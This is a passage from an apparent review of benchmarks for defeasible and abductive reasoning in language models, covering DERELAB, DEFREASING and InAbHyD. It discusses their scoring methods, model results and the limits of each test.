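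The answer "exactly one" in the second problem assumes minimal abnormality. One missing block is enough to satisfy the premises, so circumscription excludes the possibility that both are missing. Under Batens's reliability strategy, A and B are both suspect, and we can conclude only that C is on the table. Someone who gives this more cautious answer has made no logical mistake. Elio and Pelletier therefore had good reason to ask how far people follow the answers on the list, since logic cannot settle that.

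*LogicBench* (2024) turns the problems into short stories for language models. In one story, a room contains two heavy blocks, A and B, and A is "surprisingly" not on the table. That word hints that A is the exception and B is not, so a model could reach the expected answer from the wording alone.

### Conversations that change the answer

Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) avoids this by using a program to generate new conversations. Each one starts with general rules, facts about invented things (such as "The Zibber is a tool"), and a hypothesis about one of those things. The program then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to say whether the information so far supports the hypothesis, answering only yes, no or unknown.

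In the conversations about defaults, the hypothesis follows through a chain of rules that links 5 to 10 properties in the easy version and 10 to 20 in the hard one. The new facts come in three types, each adapted from Lifschitz's problems:

- **Direct updates** confirm or deny a property in the chain, or state that the object is an exception to a rule.
- **Irrelevant updates** concern a property outside the chain. Some are traps that share words with a property in it.
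- **Conflicting sources** are two experts, one more reliable than the other. If the less reliable expert denies a step in the chain, the other may contradict the denial or supply a rule that goes around the missing step.

After each of these facts, the model must also say whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. Other conversations are about kinds and subkinds, where a fact about one branch of the hierarchy should not change conclusions about a neighbouring branch. The test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, and a program works out every correct answer.

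Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, two of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Only GPT-5-mini and one of two versions of Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 answered 64% of the easy questions about defaults correctly and 55% of the hard ones. On questions about a single line of kinds and subkinds, it scored 93% and 71%. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model overall, scored 48% and 39% on defaults.

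#### What the test means by confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. Sadhu and colleagues measure this bias on questions where the model has just answered "yes", by comparing the model's accuracy after a fact that supports the hypothesis with its accuracy after a fact that defeats it. The table gives the results for defaults. The last column covers hypotheses whose correct answer at the end differed from the correct answer at the start.

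| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a defeating fact | Recognised that the defeating fact weakened the hypothesis | Ended with its first answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 48.3% |
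| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 4.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues found a significant difference in 17 of 19 comparisons and call the bias nearly universal. But the measure cannot show that a preference for confirming evidence causes the difference. The correct answer is normally still "yes" after a supporting fact, so a model that always repeated its last answer would score close to 100% in the first column and zero in the second. Separating the bias from a tendency to repeat answers would require facts that should turn a "no" into a "yes", which the measure leaves out.

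Another problem is how to score "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues describe the right response to a defeating fact as a change from "yes" to "no". But if we learn only that the Zibber is an exception to the rule that tools are made of titanium, we no longer know what it is made of. McCarthy made the same point about ostriches, and by his standard the answer should be "unknown".

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that this matters. After a defeating fact, its answer about the hypothesis was usually marked wrong. Yet when next asked about the fact's effect, it almost always answered that the fact weakened the hypothesis, and it rarely kept its first answer when it should have changed it. It had probably changed from "yes" to an answer that the scoring did not accept. Llama-3.1-70B also answered "unknown" very often, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as evasion. They argue that models recognize that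 a fact weakens the hypothesis but fail to act on it, but this apparent failure may be partly an effect of the scoring.

When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the difference fell from 67 points to 1. The models that had to answer immediately with a single word may have failed because they had no chance to work through a long chain.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues first asked about the effect of a fact, Gemma-4-31B recognised weakening in 26% of cases instead of 97%. Its accuracy on the hypothesis itself still differed by about 8 points between supporting and defeating facts. This difference grew for the other five models they retested.

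Invented names prevent a model from answering by recalling that penguins cannot fly. To see whether these names caused errors, Sadhu and colleagues also tested seven models with real names. Scores on defaults changed by less than 5 points, with no consistent direction. All seven models did better with real names on branching family trees, and Gemma-4-12B rose from 66% to 90%. Unfamiliar names may therefore make a large hierarchy harder to follow, even when the logic is the same.

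### When another kind is an exception

Most of DeReLab's defeating facts concern the object in question. Exceptions about a related kind are harder to judge. For example, if cats sleep in trees but cheetahs do not, it is less clear whether we should be less confident about some other cat. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, built 94,671 questions of this type from 8,726 generalisations about animals. In their example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat, so we conclude that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives new information and must judge whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected.

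The table gives the accuracy for each pattern of three of the twelve models, Meta's Llama 3, Mistral's Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Allaway and McKeown tested GPT-4o on a smaller set drawn from 200 generalisations.

| New information | Expected answer | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees. | more likely | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees. | more likely | 94% | 26% | 0% |
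| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees. | less likely | 94% | 51% | 99% |
| The same, when a Wumox is a cheetah. | less likely | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees. | no impact | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | no impact | 2% | 50% | 94% |

Llama 3 had the best overall F1 score, 0.64, although it almost never answered "no impact". The score averages over the three possible answers, so a model that handles the other two correctly can reach about two thirds without ever answering "no impact". Missing those questions lowers accuracy even less, because they make up only about 9% of the total. Llama 3's accuracy was 89%.

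Only the fourth row tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion. In Reiter's default logic, the rule about cats applies to Wumoxes unless something blocks it. Facts about leopards or koalas do not make it apply more strongly, and a cheetah that sleeps on the ground does not block it for other cats, so "no impact" is correct under this logic in every row but the fourth. Allaway and McKeown instead take their labels from studies of how people judge the strength of such arguments. GPT-4o's low scores in the first two rows therefore show that it disagrees with these judgements, but not that it reasons badly with defaults. Seven of the twelve models scored at least 95% on the pattern in the fourth row.

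People do not always agree with the labels either. When Allaway and McKeown had people answer 390 of the questions, the answers matched the labels 79% of the time, or 96% excluding the exceptions and the animals of another kind, as in the koala example. Some of the disputed exceptions are odd, such as the statement that moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth, which gives little reason to doubt that other moose have them.

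Most models were also more likely to answer that a conclusion had been weakened when the new information contained "not". This could explain the failures in the second row, where "koalas are not cats" contains "not" but supports the conclusion. World knowledge usually mattered little, since scores were similar whether the animals in the new information were real or invented. But in the third pattern, GPT-4 answered "less likely" 34 points less often when the animal was real, such as the cheetah, than when it was invented, possibly because it had already allowed for the exceptions it knew about.

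Allaway and McKeown used three prompts, one of which told the model to think step by step, but they limited every answer to 10 tokens. The scores therefore reflect immediate judgements, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Simplicity without exceptions

DeReLab and DeFReasing supply the exceptions, so the model does not have to explain anything. In InAbHyD, the benchmark from Sun and Saparov's *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models have to find explanations, but no rule has exceptions. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation.

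A program builds a small family tree of invented kinds, then hides some of its facts and rules. The model sees the rest of the tree along with some observations, and has to propose hypotheses that explain all the observations. One of the simplest problems with several hidden hypotheses goes as follows:

- **Known:** Amy, Barbara, Debra, Edward and Pamela are dalpists. Dalpists are liquid, moderate and brown.
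- **Observed:** Barbara, Debra and Edward are rainy. Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rompuses. Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown.
- **Hidden:** Dalpists are rainy. Dalpists are rompuses. Jerry is a dalpist.

These are entailment-based explanations, like Theorist's. Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if its hypotheses explain every observation, which is a test of validity. An answer is strongly correct if it matches the hidden hypotheses exactly. They also calculate a quality score:

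quality = (average number of uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average number of uses per hidden hypothesis)

A use is a step that relies on the hypothesis in the proof of an observation. If the proposed hypotheses leave any observation unexplained, the quality is 0. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" and "dalpists are rompuses" each have three uses. "Jerry is a dalpist" has four, because we also need it to prove that he is a rompus.

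| Proposed hypotheses | Number | Total uses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three hidden ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| the same, but with "Barbara is rainy", "Debra is rainy" and "Edward is rainy" instead of the rule about rain | 5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| the nine observations themselves | 9 | 9 | 0.3 |

All three answers are weakly correct. The general rule scores higher than the list it replaces, although it also implies that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy, which the list does not. Poole's least presumptive ordering would rank the list higher. InAbHyD therefore tests one idea of simplicity, that a few broad hypotheses are better than many narrow ones.

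The formula does not always penalise a needless hypothesis. If the three rainy dalpists were the only observations, "dalpists are wumpuses" and "wumpuses are rainy" would together explain them, with three uses each, and would receive a quality of 1 even though one rule is enough. Still, when three annotators chose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions, the score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for choosing by length alone.

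#### Results by difficulty

The difficulty depends on the height of the family tree. At height 1, a problem with several hidden hypotheses has on average 9 known facts and rules and 3 hidden hypotheses. At height 4, it has about 47 known facts and rules and between 6 and 7 hidden hypotheses.

Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Llama3-70B and, in a later revision, GPT-5.4. With one hidden hypothesis and a tree of height 1, all the models scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden hypotheses, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for every model but GPT-4o in the test without worked examples. At height 4, these models were still weakly correct at least 20% of the time, but their strong accuracy and quality were very low. Each setting had 100 problems, so a score near 50% could be off by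 about 10 points by chance.

The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama3-70B at every height. At low heights their explanations were nearly always valid but matched the hidden hypotheses noticeably less often, and reasoning did not close this gap. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height improved strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees, but examples from the simplest trees did not help much. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 and 1.5 points at height 4.

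#### The errors

Sun and Saparov describe four common errors. Models reverse a rule, proposing "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals". They repeat an observation as its own explanation. They use names that are not in the problem, often taken from the worked examples. The most common error at every height is to add unnecessary hypotheses. In one case, the hidden rule was "every gomper is rainy". The model proposed this and also "every dropant is rainy", which already follows because the problem states that dropants are gompers.

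*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides the task into generating hypotheses and selecting among them on grounds that include simplicity. By this division, the model in the gomper example failed at selection, because it had found the right rule but did not remove the redundant one.

The instructions may partly explain the gap. Sun and Saparov's sample prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but not for as few as possible, so a redundant hypothesis does not break the instructions. In ABD, the instructions ranked the goals, and GPT-5.4 followed the ranking closely. We would need to run InAbHyD with an explicit request for the fewest hypotheses to know how much of the gap comes from the models' own preferences.

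The vocabulary is a smaller concern, because the kinds have invented names. GPT-4o rewrote the program's stiff sentences in more natural English, and the models scored about the same on both versions.

### Whether the results carry over to other tasks

In *AbductionBench* (November 2026), Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues tested eight language models on 27 existing sets of abductive problems, from medical diagnosis to computer faults. When models had to write their own explanations, their average score was about 25% on one set and 79% on another, so a score on one kind of abduction is a poor guide to the others. Asking models to write out their reasoning helped when they had to link several pieces of evidence, but often made open-ended explanations worse. The benefit is consistent with DeReLab, where reasoning helped Qwen3-32B follow long chains of rules.

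One of the 27 sets is relevant to retraction. The models had to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks, giving a new answer after each of four to six turns of evidence. They rarely changed their first answer. Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or used its lowest setting where they could not switch it off, so this test shares a limitation with most of DeReLab's results. The evidence in each case also describes a single group, so a model whose first answer was right had no reason to change it. DeReLab tests retraction more directly, because many of its new facts defeat a conclusion that was justified until then.
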